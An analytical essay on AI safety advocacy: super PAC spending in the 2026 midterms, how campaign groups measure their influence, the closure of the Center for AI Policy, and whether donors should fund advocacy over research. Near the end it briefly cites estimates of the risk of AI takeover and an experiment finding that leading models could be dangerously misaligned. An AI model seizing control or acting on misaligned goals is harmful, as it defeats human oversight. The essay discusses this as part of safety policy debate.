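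It is also unclear how many campaigners hold the view Alexander attacks. He says it has become a consensus among rationalists and effective altruists, the communities that produced much of the safety movement. But in 2025 only 26% of respondents to an informal Effective Altruism Forum poll wanted to stop or pause AI globally, and few people worried about AI favored a unilateral pause, according to *AI 132 part 2 actively making it worse*. Opinion may have shifted quickly since then. The organized campaigns mostly ask for treaties, general bans or conditional pauses rather than a unilateral pause.

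Donors face a version of the same choice when they divide money between research on making AI safe and campaigns to slow it down. Herd and cousin_it (2026), in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, debated this in private, revising their statements until neither wanted further changes, and ended up much closer to agreement than when they began. The choice is more complicated for Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the movement's largest donors, because they were early investors in Anthropic, the company that would probably gain most if advocates decided to keep cautious developers ahead.

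## Election spending in the 2026 midterms

Donors can also try to change AI policy by spending on elections. A super PAC can change who wins by paying for advertisements for or against candidates. It can also change how legislators behave, because they may avoid a bill that would prompt a rich group to spend against them in their next race, or support one that would earn the group's help.

The second effect may be larger, since one well-publicized defeat can worry hundreds of legislators who never face a hostile advertisement, but it is much harder to measure. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, said in Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026) that industry donors want politicians to know they will be targets if they regulate AI without the industry's input, while safety donors want them to know they will have support.

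Both sides copied the cryptocurrency industry. According to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), the industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, put about $200 million into helping friendly candidates in both parties and attacking unfriendly ones in the 2024 elections, and Congress then passed a stablecoin law the industry wanted. Republicans also won the presidency and the Senate in 2024, which may have helped the law pass as much as Fairshake's spending did.

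A super PAC's advertisements don't have to mention its cause. One AI group spent about $372,000 on a Texas advertisement that called a Republican candidate a "MAGA warrior" without explicitly mentioning AI (Texas Tribune, 2026). A candidate who wins this way owes the group a favor, but the win doesn't show what voters think about AI.

### The rival groups

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. By April 2026, it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First Action later in 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. The group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First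 Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

| Group | Known donors | What it wants | How it spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman, at $25 million each | Light regulation under one federal law | Through one super PAC for each party |
| Public First | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei; AI company employees | Binding rules for frontier companies | Through one super PAC for each party, and a third for both |
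| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees; two unions of teachers and professors | AI safety rules and workers' rights | Mostly against candidates close to the industry |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic Party donors | Democrats who stand up to the AI industry | Against candidates close to the industry |

The two largest groups are closer on policy than their advertisements suggest. Josh Vlasto, who helps lead Leading the Future, told CNBC that the group doesn't oppose state laws and supports the version of the RAISE Act that New York enacted. Carson said preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive federal law. The groups disagree mainly over how strong federal rules must be before states give up their own.

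In October, Guardrails Action, a group related to the Guardrails Alliance, warned politicians that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to safety rules, according to Gold's *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (2026).

### The New York primary

The most expensive contest was the June 23 Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. The seat is safe for Democrats, so the primary winner was almost certain to go to Congress. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* had predicted that industry super PACs would target Alex Bores there and Scott Wiener in San Francisco, because beating two prominent authors of AI safety laws would frighten other legislators.

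Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. CNBC reports that it did so in large part because he had pushed for a tougher version of the RAISE Act before Governor Hochul weakened it. Bores had once worked for Palantir, a data company co-founded by Joe Lonsdale, one of the group's donors. He said he quit over concerns about the company's work on immigration enforcement, according to Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi's *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (2026).

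Bores complained that the attacks would deter other politicians from regulating AI. The attacks also made him famous and brought him rich allies. Public First spent about $15 million on his behalf, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Rogelberg's figure of $19 million includes spending by other safety-minded super PACs. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, had pledged $3.5 million.

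Bores still lost to Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, who won 39% of the vote. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came third. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centers, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted. No AI company had spent heavily on him, and in his victory speech he told the two big AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues "from either of you".

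It is unclear whether the industry's money defeated Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished only a few thousand votes short. Encode had campaigned for the RAISE Act, so Calvin isn't neutral, but the attacks clearly raised Bores's profile. In a race that close, they could also have caused his defeat. His own side outspent Leading the Future by about two to one, so money alone can't explain the result.

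The effect on policy was small because Lasher wants much the same rules. The warning to other politicians was also unclear, since a legislator could conclude that regulating AI brings $8 million in attacks, or that it brings national attention and even more money in support. On the same day in Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator who had defied White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, won his race for the state Senate after criticizing AI super PACs.

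Leading the Future was more careful after that. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), an analysis for The Intercept, found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. According to a summary of the findings in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the group had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26 and had $34 million left. The Intercept also found that the group had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. In October, Sam Altman, whose company's president was one of the group's biggest donors, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

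### How much the groups spent

Post-election reports gave totals from $72 million to $250 million. Most of the difference comes from what each total includes.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $72.3 million | AI super PACs' spending for and against federal candidates, from Transformer's tracker on November 6 |
| $79 million | The same kind of spending, across 68 House and Senate seats, from Molly White's Tech Influence Watch |
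| $112 million | AI and crypto super PACs together, in the general election only |
| $250 million | AI and crypto super PACs together, in primaries and the general election |

The $112 million figure comes from *Election results*, a page of White's tracker. The largest total, roughly $250 million, is mostly crypto spending. Crypto groups spent more than $170 million, according to Grigera Naón's *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (2026), and the $79 million for AI makes up the rest.

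Gage, using Transformer's tracker, gives totals of $27.9 million for the industry side and $44.4 million for the safety and populist groups, but the tracker probably omits some industry spending. CNBC found that Leading the Future alone had spent more than $24 million on primaries by the end of June, and Stan reports about $10 million more for the general election. Safety and populist groups still spent more on federal candidates than the industry did, though by a smaller margin than Gage's figures suggest.

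These totals exclude state elections. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that super PACs funded by Meta were prepared to spend $65 million on state candidates, and that Meta and Google had created a separate $10 million group for California's legislature. State races may matter as much for AI law as congressional races.

### Why win rates mislead

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, and two had yet to face voters. Public First had won ten of its 11 races, and Bores was the only candidate it supported who lost. If both sides can win about nine in ten races, a high win rate is weak evidence that either is changing results.

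A super PAC can raise its win rate by spending small sums on candidates who would win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calls this a "back the winners" strategy. It rewards loyal legislators but doesn't change who sits in Congress. Fairshake reported winning 86 of 93 races in 2026, or 92%. White found that its candidates won all 74 races where they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and about half of its money went to supporting candidates who lost.

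White's tracker shows that in the primaries, AI and crypto groups got the result they wanted in 80 of 88 seats (91%), but only 72% of their money was on the winning side. They failed more often in the races where they spent more.

The most quoted result of election night combines AI and crypto spending. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that AI and crypto groups had backed the losing side in nine of the 12 competitive races called by November 4, spending $74.7 million on that side. More than $64 million of that was crypto money spent on one race, the Ohio Senate race that Sherrod Brown won. AI groups spent only about $7 million on the losing side, across six of the nine races. The tally also combines groups on opposing sides of the AI fight, since one of the six losing candidates was a Republican whom Public First had helped in Alabama.

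Leading the Future had a poor record in competitive races. Its largest general election expense was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost to Annie Andrews. It also backed Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, who both lost, although White's figures show that its money for Buckhout went into her primary. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that also favors the industry, spent smaller sums on Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas, all of whom lost. Many candidates backed by Leading the Future won safe seats, and in Florida it supported Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat who beat a Republican backed by Public First.

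Public First's results differed by party. Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter and Bob Brooks, all Democrats, won House seats in Colorado, Ohio and Pennsylvania. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won in San Francisco and will join Congress in January, though Bores won't. But four of the five Republicans on Gage's list lost. Public First had announced a $15 million project to support Republicans, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*, because it wants both parties to adopt AI safety. The election gave it more allies among Democrats, who already favored regulation, but few new ones among Republicans.

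All ten candidates that Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance targeted in the general election lost. The groups' lists had 11 names in total because Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was on both. Nine of the ten were Republicans, who may have lost because of a national swing in which Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. The tenth, Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, is a Democrat, so his defeat is harder to attribute to that swing.

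### A wave with many causes

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of respondents called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. But in the network's October poll, only 3% chose data centers as the most important issue facing the country, and the cost of living was the most common answer, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). The two results can both be right, since someone may care a great deal about a nearby data center and still care more about grocery prices.

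Reason supports data centers but argues that they mattered in the midterms. It says nobody would have picked them as the top issue in 2024, so the 3% who now do represent a large change in two years. Voters' main complaint is that data centers raise electricity prices, which also makes them a cost-of-living issue. But Democrats who mentioned data centers in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, which left the parties less to disagree about. Candidates in harder races may also have been more willing to try the issue.

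Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose had records favorable to AI. Unless Republicans who kept their seats had less favorable records, this is not evidence that favoring AI hurt candidates, since a wave defeats incumbents of every kind. Newsweek lists data centers among the campaign's main topics, along with President Trump's approval, affordability and corruption. Andrews used the nickname "Data Center Darline" partly to argue that Graham cared more about a data center than about her constituents' living costs.

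Public First supported candidates from both parties in 2026 for the same cause. Its Democrats won, while its Republicans mostly lost. The districts differed, so the comparison is rough, but the national swing seems to explain the results better than AI money on either side.

The exit poll question also combined AI with data centers. Ohio, like Texas and Georgia, elected a Democratic governor who had taken a hard line on data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). AI safety groups can use anger about data centers to get a meeting with a new governor or legislator, but voting against a power-hungry data center nearby doesn't show support for audits of frontier models.

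The election probably did more to weaken the industry's threat to legislators than to give safety groups a similar threat. White argues that much of the crypto groups' power came from legislators' fear of their dominance, a fear that the 2026 election has greatly reduced. The same reasoning applies to Leading the Future, whose best-known target nearly won, while the general election candidate it spent the most on lost. But it has more than $20 million left and says it is focused on 2028, when there may be no Democratic wave to cause its losses or excuse them.

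### Whose interests does Anthropic's money serve?

Opponents accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it is trying to shape its industry's rules to suit itself. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, made the charge publicly in October 2025. A company that already writes safety plans and employs many safety researchers might gain if the law made its competitors do the same. Anthropic had given Public First Action $40 million by November 2026, which made the charge easier to repeat. Lasher could dismiss the argument over Bores as a quarrel between two companies.

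Anthropic's record on legislation gives the critics some evidence. The company got California to weaken SB 1047, then supported SB 53 after legislators had removed the audits. Kovacevich thinks Leading the Future might not exist if Anthropic hadn't promoted state laws, though the investors behind the group had their own reasons to oppose those laws.

According to CNBC, Anthropic's first $20 million to Public First Action can be used to educate the public about AI policy but not for political purposes. The group can still move other money from education to elections, and because it doesn't disclose its donors, outsiders can't check whether it did. Amodei and several Anthropic researchers also gave directly to the group's super PACs, where the condition doesn't apply.

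The defense is stronger on who funds the group and whom the laws regulate. Anthropic had supplied about a quarter of the money Public First Action had raised by the end of June, and Carson says that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also gave. The state laws that Public First defends would apply to Anthropic too, and they exempt startups from most of the duties, so they would do little to keep new companies out of the market.

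Carson's other organization, Americans for Responsible Innovation, has also asked for more regulation than Anthropic accepted. In 2025 it called SB 53 inadequate as a national standard, but that was before Anthropic's first gift to Public First Action, so it isn't evidence that Carson remained independent afterwards. In September 2026, after the gift, the group signed the letter demanding that government set binding safety standards, but by then Amodei was also calling for government regulation. A bill that hurt Anthropic more than its competitors would be a stricter test of Carson's independence, but no such bill has yet divided the group and Anthropic.

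Even without giving orders, a donor can influence a movement by choosing which groups get the money to grow. Anthropic gave Public First Action, which supports rules for frontier AI companies but not a halt to their work, more than 60 times what PauseAI had spent in its first three years.

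## How the groups measure their influence

A donor choosing between a lobbying group and a street movement would want to know how much each reduces the danger from AI. Nobody can observe that directly, so groups report what they can count. A meeting may lead an official to support a bill, the bill may pass, companies may comply, and that may prevent a disaster. Each count measures one of these steps and doesn't show whether the later ones happen.

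| What groups count | What it shows | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | An office was willing to listen | The official disagrees or forgets |
| Press mentions | Reporters find the group useful | Readers and officials do nothing |
| Legislators on record | A politician accepts a public link to the cause | No vote takes place, or the politician votes the other way |
| Bills passed | The subject is now law | Late amendments, weak enforcement or preemption |
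| Candidates elected | The group has a possible ally | The candidate would have won anyway, or has other priorities |

Election results are especially weak evidence of influence because most advertising from AI-funded committees is about health care, the cost of living and corruption, according to *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*.

The CeSIA essay *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues for measuring how far policymakers have been persuaded, on a four-level scale. At level 0, a policymaker knows that serious people see a big problem. At level 1 the policymaker believes them, at level 2 pushes for safety, and at level 3 keeps pushing even when doing so hurts them or leaves them isolated. The essay puts the 40 members of Congress who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control at level 0 or 1. This scale measures the goal more directly than a count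 of meetings does, but someone has to judge what a politician privately believes, and that person is often the advocate who gave the briefing.

The essay also gives a reason to distrust counts of meetings. Broockman and Kalla found that ten-minute doorstep conversations, an unusually effective form of persuasion, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. The essay infers that one half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff achieves almost nothing, and that officials need to hear a message repeatedly from different people. This inference is a stretch, because an aide whose job is to gather advice isn't much like a voter answering the door. But if the essay is right, meeting 100 people four times each could be worth more than meeting 400 people once, even though an annual report would list 400 meetings in either case.

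### The counterfactual problem

Even a law on the books doesn't show what a campaign achieved. For that, one needs the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the campaign. A simple formula illustrates the problem:

Credit = (chance of the outcome with the campaign − chance without it) × share of the gain that lasts

In a hypothetical example, a group campaigns for a state law on reporting AI incidents. The bill has a 60% chance of passing with the campaign and a 40% chance without it. If it passes, later amendments, poor enforcement and federal preemption will remove half of its value. The group's credit is (0.60 − 0.40) × 0.5 = 0.10, or a tenth of the law's full value.

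| Assumption | With campaign | Without it | Share that lasts | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.10 |
| The state would probably have acted anyway | 60% | 55% | 50% | 0.025 |
| Nobody else would have pushed the bill | 60% | 10% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Congress later overrides most of the law | 60% | 40% | 10% | 0.02 |
| Both assumptions favor the group | 60% | 10% | 90% | 0.45 |
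| Both assumptions go against it | 60% | 55% | 10% | 0.005 |
| The campaign provoked more opposition than support | 60% | 65% | 50% | −0.025 |

The most favorable positive result is 90 times the least favorable, although the bill has the same 60% chance of passing in both. If the campaign cost $1 million, that would be $2.2 million per lasting law on the most favorable assumptions and $200 million on the least favorable. People disagree about real bills across much of this range. OpenAI's Chris Lehane thinks states like California would have regulated AI anyway, while Encode's Sneha Revanur thinks even the failed SB 1047 was necessary for SB 53.

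Coalitions create another difficulty. If a bill needs both parents' groups and AI safety groups to pass, each can truthfully say that it would have failed without them, and the credit they claim may add up to more than one law. If either could have passed it alone, neither gets any credit, even though the bill would have failed if neither had worked on it. The formula therefore works better for a whole coalition than for a single member seeking donations.

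It also doesn't estimate how much the law reduces risk. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, has tried to put a value on that reduction. If a life is worth $1 million, he argues, a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths is worth $1 trillion, far more than the roughly $1 billion a year that he expects strict federal rules to cost the industry. But the result depends on the 0.1% figure. If the chance is one in a million, the benefit falls to $1 billion, about one year's costs.

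### How groups describe their own results

The groups' own reviews describe their activities more precisely than the effects. ControlAI's report for 2025 credits the group's work for Canada's hearings on superintelligence, a claim someone could check by asking the committees. PauseAI UK's review of its first year suggests that a letter from politicians may have led Google to give testers earlier access to a model, but only Google could confirm this.

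Revanur told an interviewer that "if you do everything, you will win", and that Encode often learns that something won't work only after putting a lot of resources into it. This approach is sensible when nobody knows what will succeed, but it makes the record hard to judge, because a group that tries many things can usually point to one that worked. Encode found encouragement even in Alex Bores's defeat in New York. Axios also thought the result was no sign that candidates would now avoid AI safety. They may be right, but an election can't test a claim of progress if both wins and losses count as progress.

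Two safety groups read the November midterms differently. In *Statement*, Kleinman (2026), FLI's head of US policy, declared on the group's behalf that "the pro-human movement is winning." He said that voters in both Republican and Democratic states had embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI and rebuked those who took Silicon Valley's money. He named no races and gave no figures. But many candidates with industry support won, mostly in safe seats.

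Five days later Hiscott and Hendrycks, writing for the Center for AI Safety, also called the results a success for supporters of AI regulation, but said it was unclear how much AI had affected the races for Congress. In one poll they cited, more voters named corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war than AI and data centers. Hashim, an outside observer, concluded that AI had decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures.

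The second reading fits the evidence better. Kleinman's claim is strongest for the local votes on data centers, which had little to do with FLI's call to ban superintelligence. A press statement also serves a different purpose from a newsletter, since politicians and donors like to join a winning side. The Center for AI Safety has passed up credit before. That spring, its *AISN #73* linked the new visibility of AI safety in Washington to the release of two powerful models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, which campaigners had not arranged.

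### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a small Washington group that openly lobbied Congress about catastrophic risk. In April 2024 it published a model bill, the Responsible AI Act. Under the bill, private auditors would examine the most advanced AI models, and a small federal office would check the audits and could block a model's release. A year later CAIP rewrote the bill to rely more on auditors and less on officials, hoping to attract Republicans.

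CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional offices and hosted 20 events in under two years, and news outlets featured it 46 times. It never had more than ten full-time employees. It met most of the staff responsible for AI policy about once a quarter. Three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills, for example to give a safety office more power, but none of those bills passed. CAIP would not name the offices because that would have broken Washington etiquette, so outsiders can't check the claim.

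CAIP's more visible evidence included three sponsors quoting its endorsement when they announced their bills. Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican whom CAIP had endorsed, later questioned AI companies about their security promises in language similar to its candidate survey. CAIP also said it had helped shift press coverage of AI safety from suspicion of the movement's donors to support. That shift is much harder to credit to one group, because others were talking to the same reporters and AI was changing quickly.

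In 2025 the Center for AI Policy's usual donors turned it down, and a public appeal didn't raise enough to save it. It stopped most of its work but kept a network for young advocates and a confidential service that reviews draft bills. It said it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000, to restart.

Funders gave few public reasons for declining to support CAIP. One reason CAIP heard was that third parties had advised against it. During the appeal, one commenter said small donors should be wary of stepping in after all the big funders have declined, because big funders often have private information about a group and little incentive to criticize it publicly. Another commenter, who had worked with CAIP, called its staff highly competent and well connected.

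CAIP's former staff disagree about who was to blame. One at first thought that funders opposed advocacy in general, but after talking to people who knew the funders, he gave more weight to CAIP's own mistakes. It had hired too fast, put people in the wrong jobs and lacked technical expertise. Its leaders also disagreed about direction, and two founding members left early. He wrote that "we don't really know" whether the work made a difference. He still wants someone to start a successor, and he put together a package of CAIP's internal documents to help.

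Green-Lowe puts more of the blame on the funders. He says they relied far too heavily on one colleague's loss of interest, which he attributes mostly to private reasons. He also doubts that any donor in the field has more than a "vibes-based metric" for judging one advocacy group better than another.

In the funders' defense, bad advocacy can do damage. A clumsy group may use up the little time a congressional office has for AI, make the issue partisan, or help pass a flawed law that stays in force for decades, whereas a failed research project usually just wastes money. The major funders had also supported some advocacy. Coefficient Giving had recommended a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had backed CAIP itself more than once. Coefficient has also said that it declines most proposals for a wide variety of reasons, so the reason can't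 be inferred from a refusal alone. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) asks other donors to enter the field, partly to support work that it doesn't fund.

Some readers of the former employee's account suspected that donors with a stake in Anthropic would be reluctant to fund pressure on AI companies. But Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, supported CAIP through his fund. The public evidence doesn't settle whether the funders let a useful group close or were right to stop funding a weak one.

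### What outside evaluators use as evidence

Green-Lowe wants funders to publish their criteria and score applicants against them. He once helped run competitions like this for homelessness grants, in which a program could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised. AI advocates have nothing as concrete as apartments to count, and scoring them on meetings would mostly encourage them to hold more meetings. Written criteria would still have helped CAIP. Green-Lowe says there is a good chance he would have turned down the job if he had known what donors expected.

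Grantmakers have relied partly on history. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* describes how its grant choices were influenced by the Nunn–Lugar program, through which the United States helped secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons after the Cold War. The program shows that government policy can greatly reduce a catastrophic risk, but it is little help in estimating the odds that a given grant will lead to such a policy, because that would also require counting the proposals that failed.

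Individual donors have published evaluations too. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* assesses AI policy groups one by one and expresses the most optimism about those that seek regulation to slow or pause AI. Its reason is that technical research might not make superintelligence safe in time, so a donor who disagreed could study the same groups and choose differently.

Founders Pledge, which advises donors, thinks governments will have to respond to sufficiently capable models "whatever the politics", but that it is unclear how good the response will be. Government testing bodies in the United States and Britain, and the EU's AI Office, are small and need outside experts, so it suggests that donors pay for that expertise. In the formula, this view means a higher chance that governments act without a campaign, so the useful work is making that action effective. As of 2025, Founders Pledge's AI recommendations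 also left out 501(c)(4) groups, which include many of the organizations that lobby most.

Academic studies provide stronger evidence about single steps. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on headlines, for example, had control groups, but they tested newspaper readers, who may respond differently from committee chairs. A campaign group planning to email hundreds of legislators could run a similar test by choosing at random whom to contact first, then comparing what the two sets said in public over the next few months. This would measure only early effects, and the legislators contacted first might influence the others, but it would cost little and give donors more information than a total.

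### Should money move from research to advocacy?

The CeSIA essay and both former CAIP staff members argue that the field should do more advocacy, because it already has good proposals that nobody is putting into practice. The essay's example is screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that customers can't buy the ingredients of a dangerous virus. Experts have recommended this for years and the White House's AI plan mentions it, but it is still not mandatory in the United States. The essay adds that AI will do more and more of the research, while people will still have to persuade one another.

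The essay cites estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, to show what political will might be worth. He put the risk of AI taking over at about 45% if the world carries on roughly as it does today, and at about 7% under a strong international agreement with a slowdown. He later raised the second figure to about 19%. Even the smaller reduction would be very large, but the estimates don't show how much one more advocate would improve the chance of an agreement.

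In February 2026, organizers surveyed people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a gathering of leaders in AI safety and related fields. The published results cover the 59 who agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 was 25%. They also named up to three fields that they thought most needed significantly more resources. The most common choices were advocacy, policy and governance, and advocacy aimed at companies. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14.

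This supports today's campaigns less than it appears to. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), respondents gave +0.78 to work against people using AI to seize power, for example by creating a permanent dictatorship. They gave −0.14 to work on AI itself taking over, the danger that PauseAI and ControlAI emphasize most. One critic objected that the organizers had invited people with similar views and promoted memos arguing for some of these priorities. An organizer replied that many attendees had formed their opinions earlier. The broad view in the memos was also that the field lacked talent more than money, whereas CAIP closed for lack of money.

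The usual funding figures are also becoming outdated. A former CAIP employee guessed in 2025 that direct advocacy received about $20 million a year, or 2.5% of all spending on AI safety, and thought the true share could be from 1% to 15%. Anthropic alone has since given twice that annual amount to Public First Action. Advocacy as a whole is no longer so short of money, though groups that want stricter rules than Anthropic does may still be.

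The essay takes up several objections:

- **Bad laws may last.** Dean Ball, a policy writer who takes superintelligence fairly seriously, fears that hasty rules will be hard to remove. The essay answers that waiting is worse if the risk of takeover is close to a coin flip, so the dispute is largely about the size of the risk.
- **Warnings can backfire.** Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argues that alarm without concrete proposals can lead people to join the race, as when worried people founded OpenAI. The essay replies that campaigners now have specific laws to defend and enforce.
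- **Advocates lose access.** International bodies prefer groups that look neutral. The essay accepts this and suggests that some groups work inside institutions while others apply pressure from outside.
- **A disaster will do the persuading.** The essay doubts it, because people can dismiss even striking evidence if nobody has prepared them to recognize it.

The last reply is only partly convincing. The Hugging Face hack and Coxon's resignation moved politicians and company heads further in three months than years of briefings had. Preparation seems to matter more for how governments respond once they are alarmed. That response requires both people who know the officials and rules that fit the danger.

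Simply moving money from research to advocacy could also weaken advocacy, because campaigners depend on some kinds of research. The head of CeSIA shows every policymaker he briefs the same experiment, which found that leading models could be dangerously misaligned. He wants donors to pay for more demonstrations like it, and for studies of what persuades officials and whether their views are changing. Donors would do better to cut funding for policy papers that no official will read.
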